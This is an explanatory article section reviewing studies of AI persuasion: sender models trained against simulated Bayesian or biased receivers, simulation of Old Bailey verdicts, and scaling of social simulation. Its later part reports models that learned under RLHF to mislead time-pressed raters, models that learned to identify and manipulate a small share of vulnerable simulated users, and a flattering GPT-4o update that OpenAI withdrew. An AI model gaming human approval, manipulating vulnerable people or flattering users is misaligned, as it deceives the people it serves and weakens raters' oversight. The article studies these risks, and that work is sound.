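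The receiver was always a model. Cheng and You recruited 45 people only to read 149 transcripts and judge whether the receiver model's changes of stance were reasonable. These readers found the changes reasonable, on the whole, in both direction and size. The sender in those transcripts was DeepSeek-R1, so the readers didn't assess the trained model. They also might not have responded the same way themselves, even where they found the receiver's response reasonable.

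Another problem with using this result as evidence about human biases is that the receivers were language models, which Cheng and You chose partly because earlier work suggests that they approximate Bayesian reasoning. To the extent that they do, the sender learned to persuade something close to a Bayesian. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues chose replies using a reward model trained on real changes of opinion, and they tested it on new people.

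### Do simulated people make human mistakes?

Researchers can make simulated receivers more human by giving them human errors. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) told language models to follow a particular updating rule, such as Grether's, when judging criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

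Large models could roughly follow a given rule for updating their beliefs. After hearing the evidence most favourable to the prosecution, GPT-5 convicted 87% of the time when told to follow Bayes' rule, but 26% when told to stay closer to its prior. Small models followed such rules unreliably, so Cheng and colleagues trained three of them, giving a higher reward the closer a model's stated belief was to the correct result under the rule. Training reduced the average error by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range.

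The remaining errors are large, averaging between 0.17 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25 if the correct beliefs were spread evenly over that scale. To guard against an error of 0.17, a prosecutor would have to aim for a posterior of 0.67, which would win a conviction only 45% of the time.

Training a sender against a mixture of these simulated receivers produced 2.5% to 12% more change in belief than training it against Bayesian ones alone. The advantage held even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini. This supports the idea that training against varied receivers helps a sender, but all the receivers were language models. Even a model that follows Grether's rule perfectly resembles a person only as far as the rule describes how people update their beliefs.

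Cheng and colleagues made one comparison with real decisions, using 56,623 Old Bailey cases from 446 court sessions. They estimated Grether's two exponents for each session from its verdicts. Giving these exponents to the stronger language models improved the match with the real verdicts by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%, compared with asking the models to act as a judge. This is encouraging, but the exponents also reflect how often each session convicted, and that alone could improve the match. The historical record also doesn't establish who was guilty, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether the courts reasoned badly or had different priors.

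Larger models might simulate people better without special instructions. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* with 85 models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and 35 stronger models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models predicted people's answers to opinion surveys, their choices in psychology experiments, and changes in their lives over time. In all three areas, predictions improved steadily with training compute. Among the best models at each level of compute, compute explained 97% of the variation in average error on the psychology experiments.

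However, the averages don't show the cases that matter most to someone trying to exploit a bias. On at least a third of the psychology tasks, Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve performance. Larger models were no better calibrated to biases such as risk aversion, or to some of the shortcuts people use when applying what they learned in one task to another. The researchers also trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on the human data, but on four of the five hardest tasks the larger ones still weren't significantly better than the smaller ones.

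Simulations are also more accurate for some populations than others. Models' general ability explained 60% of the differences in how well they predicted Canadians' survey answers, but only 6% for Pakistanis, who appear much less often in the training text. A sender who relied on simulation might therefore understand one audience fairly well and another poorly.

Ziems and colleagues tested models before any post-training and only on multiple-choice questions, so their results aren't direct evidence of how a chatbot would simulate someone in an argument. They chose such models because post-training tends to make a model's answers less varied than people's. This would be a serious defect in a simulated audience, because the sender's best policy depends heavily on the mix of receivers. Cheng and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can overestimate how rational people are. A sender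 who made the same mistake would choose something like Yu and colleagues' Bayesian design, which barely outsold random inspections.

### Learning what people approve of

A sender can also learn to exploit a bias without trying to. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and raters can only reward answers that seem good to them.

Suppose a model is right half the time. Raters approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 60%. If it learns to make its wrong answers look better, so that raters approve 70% of them, its approval rate rises to 80% although it is no more accurate. The share of approved answers that are right falls from 75% to 56%.

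In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions on long texts and 18 points for programming problems.

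The people judging the answers were short of time, and they may have had good reason to trust fluent, detailed answers until training made fluency and detail unreliable signs of accuracy. The result shows that training on approval can make a model misleading without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that these people departed from Bayes' rule.

Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models could also learn whom to mislead. They trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A prosecutor who could identify which judges over-react would no longer face the risk of designing for a mixed group. But the researchers built the vulnerability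 into the simulated users, so the study doesn't show how many real people have one or how easily a model could identify them.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it to users because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

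In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. These results suggest that training on such ratings could push a model to agree with people more, whether or not the participants were reasoning badly.
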